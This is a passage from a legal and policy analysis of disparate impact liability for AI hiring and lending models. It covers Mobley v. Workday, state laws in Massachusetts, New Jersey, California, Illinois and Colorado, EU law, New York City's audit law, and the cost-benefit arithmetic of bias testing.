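Rejected applicants and state attorneys general can still bring disparate impact cases when federal agencies decline to. The most closely watched private lawsuit over an AI model, *Mobley v. Workday*, began in February 2023. Workday is a vendor whose software is used by more than 11,500 organizations, so a ruling against it could affect far more jobs than a ruling against any single employer.

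### Can a vendor be liable?

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. According to his complaint, he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017, and every employer turned him down. One was Hewlett Packard, where he was already doing similar work on contract. Another sent a rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. His résumé lists a 1995 degree from Morehouse, one of the historically Black colleges that Karvonen and Marks used as a signal of race in their experiment. He claims Workday's screening tools were trained on biased data and have a disparate impact by race, age and disability.

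Workday replied that discrimination law regulates employers and that Workday only sells software. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this defense in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Title VII and the federal laws on age and disability discrimination define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate to it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants, whether a person or a program does the work. A company that sells spreadsheets would not be liable if an employer used one to filter out everyone over 40, because the spreadsheet plays no part in judging the applicants. According to Mobley, Workday's tools recommend some candidates and reject others.

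At the hearing, Lin asked about a vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that nobody could sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless the employer knew about the filter. Lin concluded that if vendors were exempt, apparently nobody would be liable.

Lin dismissed Mobley's own claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley had argued that Workday knew about its tools' effects, but under appeals court precedent, knowing that a policy harms a group is not the same as intending the harm. The case therefore depends on disparate impact. If courts adopted the Office of Legal Counsel's narrow reading of Title VII, the race claim would probably fail too.

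Mobley had no selection rates when he sued, so Lin relied on his unbroken run of rejections across many employers and industries. That was enough for a complaint, which only has to be plausible, but it is weak evidence of a disparity. Columbus' BIN 1230, in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (2026), reports the plaintiffs' figures for 2024, when people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday and employers made more than 27 million offers. That is about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance of success, only about one person in 2,700 would fail 100 times in a row, as Mobley did. But people's chances vary widely, and someone with a 3% chance each time would fail 100 times in a row about one time in 20.

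### The age collective

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley invite other people to join his age claim. The federal age discrimination law allows collective actions, which each person must choose to join. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations." According to Labor and Employment Law Insights, Workday told the court that employers had rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its system in that period. More than 15,000 people have joined the action.

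One of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a résumé with those in a job posting and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. Workday says employers can turn the tool off or ignore its ratings. Lin reasoned that the central question, whether the system puts older applicants at a disadvantage, has one answer for everyone in the group, however much weight each employer gives the ratings. The standard at this stage is low, and meeting it only means that other applicants receive notice of the lawsuit.

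The age claim has a legal weakness that the race claim does not. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have held that the age discrimination law does not let job applicants, as opposed to employees, sue for disparate impact. Those courts cover six states, including Illinois and Florida. Lin ruled the other way on March 6, 2026. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* calls Workday's arguments "sketchy," which is too dismissive of a position that two appeals courts have accepted. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July Lin refused to let Workday take the question to the Ninth Circuit immediately. The plaintiffs could therefore win at trial and still lose the age claim on appeal. Employers also have an easier defense under the age law than under Title VII, because they need only show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

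### Who has the data?

The plaintiffs suing Workday have struggled to get the numbers they need for a disparate impact case. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) describes a ruling of May 29, 2026, in which Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over the results of its own bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Beeler held that Workday did not waive the tests' confidentiality by telling the public that it tests for bias. She also held that Workday does not control its customers' applicant data, although some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for it.

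Beeler did order Workday to produce its EEO-1 reports, the annual workforce counts that the EEOC has proposed to end. Because Workday screens its own applicants with the same tools, the reports could help show what the company knew about possible disparities. They cannot supply the missing selection rates.

On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability discrimination. A class generally includes everyone who fits its definition unless they opt out, so it could be much larger than the age collective. Workday opposed the request on November 10 and also asked Lin to break up the collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes both filings. Workday argues that two different companies built the three disputed features with different data, that each employer sets them up differently,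 and that recruiters make the decisions. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 people who joined the collective.

Workday's most damaging argument is that applicants also did badly at employers that never used the disputed features. The plaintiffs' declarations describe rejection or silence from 112 employers that had turned on at least one feature and from nearly 500 that had not. If applicants did just as badly without the AI, the AI may not be the cause. But these are the experiences of people who chose to join a lawsuit, and a proper test would compare older and younger applicants' selection rates with and without each feature. Workday points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data obtained so far do not include it. This leaves a real gap in the plaintiffs' case, but it does not show whether the tools disadvantage older people.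 Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If she denies class certification and breaks up the collective, applicants could still sue individually, but few could afford the necessary experts.

### Massachusetts and Earnest

A state attorney general can investigate without first finding thousands of plaintiffs. On July 10, 2025, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a settlement with Earnest Operations, which used AI models to decide who could borrow (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Massachusetts acted under its own Consumer Protection Act, which bans unfair practices, so it can bring similar cases even though the CFPB has dropped the effects test from Regulation B.

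The state objected to two parts of Earnest's underwriting. One was a score that used the average default rate of borrowers from the applicant's college, which the state said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Such a rate may help predict repayment, but it also penalizes reliable borrowers for defaults by others from their college. The other was the use of "knockout" rules, which automatically rejected some applicants before the model considered anything else about them. ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025) describes these rules as part of a three-stage process that Earnest had used since 2014. One rule rejected applicants who were neither citizens nor permanent residents. A person wrote that rule, so it is not an example of a disparity that a model learned.

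The state also faulted Earnest for failing to test its models. Under the settlement, the company must test for fair lending problems every year, set up procedures for governing its AI, stop using certain inputs and report to the attorney general, according to the National Law Review. These duties bind only Earnest, and no court ruled on the allegations, but other lenders in Massachusetts now know what the state is likely to demand if it investigates them.

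### New Jersey, California and Illinois

New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules in December 2025, the same month the Justice Department removed its own from the Title VI regulations. The rules interpret the state's Law Against Discrimination and cover employment, housing, credit, contracts and places open to the public. They apply to unintended effects and to automated tools, including those an employer buys from a vendor. An employer must show that a practice with a disparate impact is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest, and it can still lose if a less discriminatory alternative exists. This test is harder to pass than the "rational business purpose" test that the Office of Legal Counsel proposes for Title VII. New Jersey does not require companies to test their models, but a company that has never measured its results by group will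 struggle to defend those results. People can sue under the state law without waiting for the government to act.

California's employment rules on automated decision systems, which took effect on October 1, 2025, also cover unintended effects and come closer to rewarding employers for testing. In a discrimination case, a court or agency may consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, what they found and what the employer did about it. Employers therefore have a better defense if they test well and act on the results, but they create evidence against themselves if they find a disparity and ignore it. The rules do not require testing, but employers must keep data from their automated systems for four years, which would preserve some of the records that plaintiffs could lose if the EEOC rescinds the Uniform Guidelines.

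Beeler's ruling in the Workday case complicates this reward. A company can keep its bias tests confidential by running them through its lawyers, but it would probably have to give up that confidentiality to use the results in its defense. It may have to choose before it knows what the tests will show.

California's law may also protect applicants who live elsewhere. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that on June 22, 2026, Lin let plaintiffs from other states proceed under the state's employment discrimination law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. She also held that a vendor is liable for its own conduct under that law, so the plaintiffs do not have to prove that each employer broke it. Many AI companies have their headquarters in California, so if the ruling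 stands, applicants across the country could sue them under the state's law even if they can no longer bring disparate impact claims under federal law.

An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act took effect on January 1, 2026. An employer now violates the act if it uses AI in hiring, promotion, discipline or similar decisions in a way that "has the effect of" discriminating against a protected group, even if it did not intend to discriminate. The amendment also prohibits employers from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group and requires them to tell people when they use AI for these decisions. The parcel company whose model scored applicants by the side of the city they lived in could face a claim under both the effects clause and the zip code clause.

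The Illinois amendment does not mention the business necessity defense. A court might read that defense into the word "discriminating," but employers cannot yet count on that. The amendment does not require employers to test for bias, and they get no benefit under it for doing so. New York City, by contrast, requires annual bias audits of some hiring tools.

### Colorado's two laws

Colorado went further than any of these states and then retreated before its law took effect. In May 2024 Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205, the first comprehensive state law on AI. It covered "high-risk" systems, those that are a substantial factor in decisions about matters such as jobs, education and health care. It required the companies that build such systems (developers) and those that use them (deployers) to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination."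 The act defined this to include an unlawful "impact" as well as unlawful treatment, so it covered unintended effects.

The act also required work that would have been hard to do without testing. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) says developers had to disclose how they evaluated and reduced discrimination, while deployers had to adopt a risk management policy, complete annual impact assessments and review their systems every year. An impact assessment had to analyze whether the system posed a risk of algorithmic discrimination and describe what the deployer had done about it. A company that met these requirements would be legally presumed to have used reasonable care.

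Polis complained of a "complex compliance regime" even as he signed the act, and he soon formed a group to revise it. The legislature later postponed the act's start to June 30, 2026.

President Trump singled out Colorado's law in Executive Order 14365, which he signed on December 11, 2025. He warned that the law might "force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. The order also created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the administration needed a court or Congress to do it.

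xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Colorado on April 9, 2026, arguing that the law would violate the First Amendment by forcing it to retrain Grok to express the state's views on fairness. It also claimed that key terms such as "reasonable care" were too vague and that Colorado was regulating business in other states. The speech argument is stronger for a chatbot's answers to political questions than for a score used to choose which job applicants to interview, and the law covered only systems that play a substantial part in decisions like hiring.

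On April 24 the Justice Department moved to join the case with a claim of "compelled discrimination." It argued that Colorado would hold companies liable on "statistics alone," so they would have to adjust their models by race and sex, and that in hiring or admissions a gain for one group means a loss for another. The Office of Legal Counsel made the same constitutional argument against Title VII a few weeks later. The argument fits Colorado's law poorly because the act required reasonable care, not equal results, and counted only "unlawful" impacts as discrimination. The department's second claim, which had more support in the text, was that the act authorized unequal treatment by exempting AI systems used to widen a pool of applicants in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination." Colorado could have answered that inviting more people to apply differs from favoring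 some of them in the selection.

The court never decided either question. xAI and the state's attorney general jointly asked for a pause, and the court barred the attorney general from enforcing the act until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction. The pause also covered violations of any replacement the legislature passed that session.

Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026. It applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. The table draws on Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*.

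| | 2024 act | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Risk management policy | Deployers | Dropped |
| Impact assessments and reviews | Deployers, every year | Dropped |
| What developers must document | How they evaluated and reduced discrimination, among other things | Intended and harmful uses, types of training data, known limitations and risks |
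| Rights of a rejected person | Notice, correction of data, human review | The same rights, with more detailed rules |
| Who can enforce the law | Attorney general | Attorney general, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem |

The replacement therefore does not require anyone to look for a disparity. A developer must tell its customers about known risks, but one that has never compared results by group may not know of any disparity to report. A human reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision and must not simply defer to the model. This review could help an applicant whose file contained an error, but it is a poor substitute for comparing results by group, because a person who reconsiders one file cannot see that a model selects 30% of one group and 21% of another.

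Companies in Colorado still face some pressure to test their AI systems. The state's ordinary discrimination laws apply to decisions made with AI, and SB 26-189 tells courts to divide liability between the developer and the deployer according to fault. It also voids contract terms that shift one party's liability for discrimination to the other. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, a separate state privacy law requires some companies to disclose whether they have evaluated their profiling systems for accuracy, fairness or bias, though a company that hasn't can comply by saying so.

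The governor and much of the industry had wanted a simpler law from the start, so the federal government was not solely responsible for the repeal. The episode does not show whether mandatory impact assessments reduce discrimination, because no company ever had to complete one under the act.

The new law may not end the conflict. xAI had until June 11 to file a new request for an injunction and had signaled that it would, and Davis Wright Tremaine warned that such a request could delay the law's January start. The FTC also criticizes Colorado in its draft policy on AI accuracy. The White House has sent Congress a legislative framework that would override many state AI laws. An override by Congress would be far more legally secure than one by an agency, but a law aimed only at AI regulation might leave general discrimination laws like New Jersey's untouched.

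### Indirect discrimination in Europe

An American vendor that sells a hiring model in Europe is subject to laws against indirect discrimination, which no US agency can weaken. Under European Union law, a neutral rule or practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Britain adopted the idea in 1975 under the influence of *Griggs*, and its Equality Act 2010 allows such a practice only if it is a "proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim."

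The main difference from Title VII is that applicants in Europe do not have to prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists. Once they show a disadvantage, the employer must justify its practice, and the justification can fail if a less harmful practice would have served the same aim. The employer in the worked example would have to explain why it did not use the second, equally accurate model. European law also has no four-fifths rule, so courts judge case by case whether a disadvantage is large enough.

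A British case is especially useful to people challenging a model that nobody can explain. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), civil servants had to pass a test to qualify for promotion, and older and ethnic minority candidates failed it more often than others, for reasons nobody knew. The UK Supreme Court held that the candidates had to show that the test produced the gap, but not why it did. The employer could still try to justify the test.

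European applicants have as much trouble getting data as Mobley has had. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else or on what grounds. But a court may treat an employer's refusal to disclose any information as one sign of discrimination.

Neither body of law generally requires private employers to test their models, but British public bodies have a duty to consider equality when they make decisions. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using facial recognition without taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The police could not rely on the vendor's assurances because the vendor had kept its training data secret. The court ruled against the police without finding that the software was biased.

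The EU's AI Act also requires checks by private developers of models for hiring and credit scoring, which it classifies as high-risk. These developers must examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. They must also document how they measured potentially discriminatory effects. The act doesn't limit how large a gap between groups can be, so a developer could meet these requirements and still sell a model that an employer cannot lawfully use under the rules on indirect discrimination.

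Finding and correcting bias is harder because EU privacy law tightly restricts the use of data on ethnicity, religion and health. The AI Act allows developers of high-risk systems to use such data for this purpose, but only if other data, such as artificial records, would not work, and they must delete the sensitive data afterward. Companies can test for disparities by sex and age more easily because that data is not restricted in the same way.

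These duties were to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and member states agreed to postpone them until December 2, 2027, for hiring and credit models. The law on indirect discrimination applies in the meantime.

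## Does weaker enforcement reduce testing?

Few American laws require a private company to compare its model's results across groups. Most only make the company liable for an unjustified disparity and leave it to decide whether testing for one is worth the money. When federal agencies stop bringing cases, companies have less financial reason to test, even if every existing duty to test remains. This suggests that many will test less, but the evidence that they have done so is still thin, and most of it comes from firms that sell the tests.

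### The arithmetic of testing

A company that does not test its model runs a risk with an expected cost of:

chance of an unjustified disparity × chance of liability if there is one × size of the loss

Testing pays for itself if this figure is higher than the cost of testing the model and repairing any disparity.

Suppose, for illustration, that a lender would spend $0.2 million on testing and repair. Its model has a 30% chance of having a disparity the lender could not justify, and a successful claim would cost $20 million. When federal examiners look for disparate impact, such a disparity leads to liability 10% of the time. Not testing therefore costs the lender $0.6 million on average (0.3 × 0.10 × $20 million), which is more than it would spend on testing and repair, so it tests.

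If the chance of liability falls to 0.5%, not testing costs only $0.03 million, and the lender saves money by skipping the tests. But few lenders could avoid the outcome standard entirely. Suppose 40% of this lender's business is mortgages, which the Fair Housing Act still covers, or loans in states with their own disparate impact rules. The original chance of liability then applies to that 40%, and the 0.5% chance applies to the rest.

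| Situation | Expected cost of not testing | Does spending $0.2 million on testing pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of liability | $0.60 million | Yes |
| 0.5% chance of liability | $0.03 million | No |
| 10% for 40% of the business, 0.5% for the rest | $0.26 million | Barely |

The lender breaks even on testing when the chance of liability is about 3.3%, or when about 30% of its business still carries the old liability risk. In the last row, it tests because of its mortgages. If it uses the same model for car loans, car loan applicants benefit too. A lender with a separate model for each product could test only the mortgage model.

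The chance of liability depends on whether anyone brings a claim and whether the claim succeeds. A 10% chance could mean that 40% of disparities lead to a claim and a quarter of those claims succeed. If only 2% lead to a claim and the claims are as strong as before, the chance falls to 0.5%. The end of federal examinations and investigations lowers the chance of liability mostly by reducing the number of claims, because private plaintiffs seldom have the data to notice a disparity.

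The incentive to test also depends on company size, because a test costs a small company nearly as much as a large one, while the possible loss grows with the number of people the model rejects. Testing pays for any company that could lose more than about $6.7 million if the chance of liability is 10%, or more than about $133 million if the chance is 0.5%. Many small employers therefore had no financial reason to test even before enforcement weakened, and some of the largest companies still have one.

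A vendor with 100 customers could spread the $0.2 million cost among them at $2,000 each. But it would have to test without data on each customer's own applicants. Its incentive to test also depends on whether courts hold vendors liable, as the plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* want.

Repairing a disparity can also lead to a claim of disparate treatment. If a repair has a 1% chance of leading to such a claim for $20 million, the expected cost of testing and repair rises by $0.06 million, which would cancel the small gain in the last row of the table.

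### When a company is better off not knowing

Testing also creates records, and rejected applicants who sue can demand the relevant ones from the employer through a process called discovery. A report showing that a model selects 30% of one group and 21% of another could give them most of what they need for the first step of a disparate impact case. If the report also describes an equally accurate model with a smaller gap, it helps them with the third step, where they must show that the employer refused to adopt such an alternative. This is harder to show if the employer never looked for one.

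Knowing about a disparity can also make losing a lawsuit more expensive. Under Title VII, a worker who wins on disparate impact alone can get back pay and legal fees but not punitive damages, which Congress reserved for intentional discrimination. The judge in Mobley's case held that knowing about a disparity does not amount to intending it, but an email in which managers welcome the disparity could help prove intent. The federal age discrimination law doubles back pay when a violation is willful, which includes reckless disregard of the law, and an ignored test report could help prove willfulness.

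The lender's $0.2 million consists of $0.05 million for the test and an average of $0.15 million for repairs, since a repair costs $0.5 million and is necessary 30% of the time. When the chance of liability is 10%, the expected cost of leaving a known disparity in place is at least $2 million, so the lender repairs it. When the chance is 0.5%, the expected cost is only $0.1 million, so the lender would rather not pay for the repair. If plaintiffs obtain the test report and it raises the chance of liability to 2%, the expected cost is $0.4 million, which is still less than the $0.5 million repair.

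| Choice when the chance of liability is normally 0.5% | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Do not test | $0.03 million |
| Test, leave any disparity, keep the report confidential | $0.08 million |
| Test, leave any disparity, lose control of the report | $0.17 million |
| Test and repair any disparity | $0.20 million |

Even a free test would make the lender worse off if plaintiffs could get the report. Cheaper testing tools therefore do little on their own to increase testing when enforcement is weak. A company gains from finding a disparity only if it is worth fixing, and the threat of liability is a large part of what makes it worth fixing.

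Companies can reduce the legal risk of a test report by having lawyers direct the work. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and it kept Workday's bias tests from the plaintiffs. It does not protect the underlying facts, so plaintiffs who get the applicant records can do the same calculation. A company that limits who sees a report may also keep it from the engineers who could fix the model.

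Congress tried to remove this problem for lenders in 1996. It created a privilege for voluntary "self-tests" of compliance with the credit and housing laws, provided that the lender acts to correct likely violations it finds. Under Regulation B, a self-test must create information that is not available from the lender's own loan files. Sending people who pose as borrowers qualifies, but comparing the approval rates of real applicants does not. A name-swap test might qualify because it uses invented applications. If so, the law gives name-swap tests more protection than comparisons of approval rates, even though name-swap tests cannot detect most disparate impact.

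### New York City's audit law

New York City tried to overcome employers' incentive not to test by requiring them to do so. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring and promotion. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor calculate adverse impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity every year. It must also post a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply with the law even if the audit finds a large disparity.

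*Null Compliance* (2024), a study by researchers from Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute, examined how employers responded. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students and researchers found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

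The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used any hiring software, and others may have posted an audit where the students could not find it. The law also lets employers judge for themselves whether it covers them. The city's rules apply only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. So two employers could use the same model in slightly different ways, and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said that, to comply, it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York.

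The published results look too good to be representative. Only 9 of the 386 ratios in the reports were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. In a companion study, people in the auditing industry said many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer removed a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories before the study began, though it may have stopped using the software. The reports also left out about a fifth of the ratios, because the city lets auditors exclude groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

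The researchers suggest that lawyers may advise an employer to break the city's law rather than publish evidence for a federal case. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. If publishing a bad ratio raised the chance of a $20 million claim by three percentage points, the expected cost to the employer would be $600,000. Hiding the report would be cheaper even if the city were certain to catch the employer and impose the maximum penalty.

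The city could easily miss violations of its AI hiring law. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 through June 2025 and called it "ineffective," according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had found one problem in audits from 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff phoned the city's hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the agency.

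Timko and Schmidt, consultants at a firm that sells these audits, add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one test caller to complain to the employer. They also report that the 32 companies came from lists of published audits compiled by researchers and civil liberties groups. The city's review therefore missed companies that had posted nothing. The agency fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations but declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint.

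Enforcement may now become stricter. A new commissioner, Sam Levine, took over in 2026 with more money and staff, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. If many more audits appear while the law stays the same, that would be good evidence that enforcement drives compliance.

The city's experience so far supports only part of the argument about incentives. It suggests that employers publish few audits when the chance of a penalty is low. But the study counted published audits, not tests, and had no earlier period for comparison. It also took place when the EEOC was still pursuing disparate impact claims and had just issued guidance on hiring software. Fear of federal enforcement may have encouraged private testing while discouraging publication. The federal retreat could then reduce testing but make publication less risky,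 though private lawsuits would still deter companies from publishing.

### Reported changes since April 2025

The most direct claims of a fall in testing come from two companies that provide it to lenders. BLDS, a consulting firm, analyzes credit models for disparities and looks for alternatives, and SolasAI licenses software that does similar work. In May 2026, they joined two nonprofits in suing the CFPB for removing the effects test from Regulation B.

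National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* reports that the two companies sued because they expect demand to fall. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), both allege that clients have already cut their spending. SolasAI adds that potential clients paused contract talks before the rule came out and that it had to delay raising money from investors. It had also expected to grow by testing lenders' marketing models, but the CFPB narrowed the rules on discouraging applicants at the same time.

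The timing fits the incentive argument, since clients had apparently begun to adjust months before the rule took effect in July 2026. The companies also blame the CFPB for suggesting that efforts to reduce disparate impact encourage intentional discrimination. That suggestion makes their product look legally risky as well as unnecessary.

These allegations come from companies with a stake in the case, which must show that the rule harms them in order to sue. They do not say how many clients or how much money they have lost. A lender that spends less on consultants may have moved the work to its own staff. The allegations are therefore reasonable evidence that some lenders are buying fewer outside tests, but weaker evidence that lenders as a group are testing less.

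The FTC has reduced some companies' existing obligations. Cooley's *FTC Is Latest Federal Agency to End Disparate Impact Claims* reports that on August 7, 2026, the FTC announced it would no longer bring disparate impact claims under any law or treat discrimination as an unfair business practice. It then changed what it called "certain compliance-related obligations" in three settlements with two car dealers, Napleton and Passport Auto Group, and with a person formerly associated with a third dealer, Coulter. The FTC had accused the dealers of charging Black or Latino customers more.

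The commission did not say in its announcement which obligations it had changed, so it is unclear whether the dealers can now do less testing. The larger effect is probably on future cases. Settlements are one of the few ways an American company takes on a specific duty to test, as Earnest did in Massachusetts, and the FTC will no longer seek them on the basis of disparate impact.

Measuring a general decline would require comparing how often the same lenders, employers and AI developers tested before April 2025 with how often they test now. Surveys would need careful wording, because a company that has replaced a full comparison of selection rates with a quick name-swap test could truthfully say that it still tests for bias. Tests that companies run through their lawyers would be especially hard to count.

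### What companies and lawyers predicted

Some companies said early on that they would not change their testing. Shortly after Trump signed the April 2025 order, Dave Girouard, the chief executive of the lender Upstart, told Axios that Upstart had advanced fairness testing and did not "expect to change anything in that regard" (*The latest blow to civil rights in the workplace*). Upstart's business depends on persuading banks and borrowers to trust its model, so it has more reason to keep testing than a company that uses a model only to save time.

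Girouard was describing a plan, and he did so a year before the CFPB abandoned the effects test. He was also speaking only about testing. A lender can keep its promise to test and still repair fewer of the disparities it finds, and Upstart had earlier rejected its outside monitor's approach to choosing a fairer model.

Employers' lawyers were also cautious. Marc Mandelman, who usually represents management, told Axios that the order "won't necessarily change employer practices," though his firm was considering using it to get current cases dismissed. In *President Trump Issues Executive Order Deprioritizing Disparate Impact Theory of Discrimination* (2025), Crowell & Moring told private employers to expect plaintiffs to keep using statistics in discrimination cases.

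Opponents of the retreat predicted the reverse. The National Fair Housing Alliance said the CFPB's rule would free lenders to use models that needlessly exclude creditworthy people. The arithmetic above is compatible with both predictions, because it implies that companies' responses will depend on their size, their reputation and how much of their business stays under the outcome standard.

### Other reasons to test

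A company may have reasons to test that do not depend on the current administration, such as profit. If a credit model wrongly rejects reliable borrowers from a small group, the lender loses their business, and comparing results by group can reveal the mistake. This motive is strongest when the fix makes the model more accurate and disappears when the fairer model is slightly less accurate.

Banks must also manage "model risk," the danger of losing money because a model is wrong. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) replaced their main guidance on the subject, which dated from 2011. According to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*, banks should generally validate a model before using it, with more rigor for complex and important models, and should also check models they buy from vendors.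 American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* reports that the regulators excluded generative AI and AI agents from the guidance because the technology is changing quickly.

This kind of validation mainly tests whether a model predicts well, which a bank can do without comparing groups. But it gives the bank much of what a disparity test requires, including analysts and records of how past loans performed. To run that test on car loans and credit cards, the bank would still have to estimate applicants' race.

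In November 2026 the OCC issued a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. The bulletin announcing it is titled *Super Intelligence* (2026), the term the agency now uses for artificial intelligence. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) traces the term to a recent executive order. Examiners are to look more closely at uses with serious consequences, and the OCC considers credit decisions higher risk, according to Crowell & Moring.

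The OCC's framework creates no duty to test. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework sets no enforceable standards and that the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves. An examiner may well ask how a bank tested its credit model, but the OCC told examiners in 2025 to stop looking for disparate impact, so the bank has little reason to fear a follow-up question about approval rates by race.

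Customers may put more pressure on vendors than regulators do. In the first month of New York's audit law, the Cornell and Data & Society researchers found 19 audit reports, including five from software vendors that the law did not cover. Those vendors probably hoped to reassure employers that did need an audit. This pressure depends partly on the law, because employers will care less about a vendor's results if they do not expect to be held responsible for them. Vendors also have little to gain from showing customers a bad result.

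Insurance could either increase or reduce testing. According to a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, cited in American Banker, US lawsuits related to generative AI rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and standard policies leave significant gaps in coverage. The number of lawsuits in 2021 was presumably tiny, and the count is not limited to discrimination. A company without coverage would bear the whole loss from a claim, so it has more reason to test. An insurer that offered coverage could require test results, but a company that expected bad results might prefer to go uninsured.

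Lenders also have reason to be cautious because a new administration could quickly change some federal policies. Applicants have five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so a person rejected in August 2026 could sue as late as August 2031, well after the next president takes office in January 2029. Cooley points out that a future FTC could reverse the August 2026 statement without a formal rulemaking.

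Suppose the lender in the example thinks there is a 50% chance that the risk of liability for today's loans will return to 10%. Not testing then costs an average of $0.32 million, and testing pays again. But if the act's good-faith defense for lenders that followed the CFPB's rule has a 50% chance of working, the expected cost falls to about $0.17 million, and testing no longer pays. The lender also has to guess whether the courts will hold that the act covers disparate impact. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the lower federal courts to do so if they reach the question, but expects the claims to face "strong headwinds" at the Supreme Court.

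A rejected applicant has only 180 or 300 days, depending on the state, to file a charge under Title VII, so employers have less to fear from claims about past decisions. However, the Supreme Court held in a 2010 case about Chicago firefighters that applicants can challenge each new use of a test, even if the employer adopted it years before. An employer that still uses its 2026 model in 2029 could therefore face a more active EEOC over the people it rejects that year. If it has stopped recording selections by group, it will have trouble measuring any disparity before an investigator asks.

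## Which standard fits behavior that nobody designed?

Under an outcome standard, a plaintiff can begin a case by showing that selection rates differ between groups. Under an intent standard, the relevance of that difference depends on what "intent" means, and American lawyers use the word in at least five ways. Using the same model can count as intentional discrimination in one of these senses and not in the others.

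### Five meanings of intent

The narrowest meaning is a purpose to harm a group. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts ranked every veteran who passed a civil service exam above every nonveteran, whatever their scores. In 1971 Helen Feeney earned the second-highest score for a job with the Board of Dental Examiners, but the state ranked her sixth, behind five male veterans. The Court accepted that legislators must have known most veterans were men. It still upheld the law, because a discriminatory purpose means acting at least partly "because of," not merely "in spite of," the harm to a group. *Feeney* was a constitutional case, but courts apply a similar rule in employment law, and Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination against Workday failed under it.

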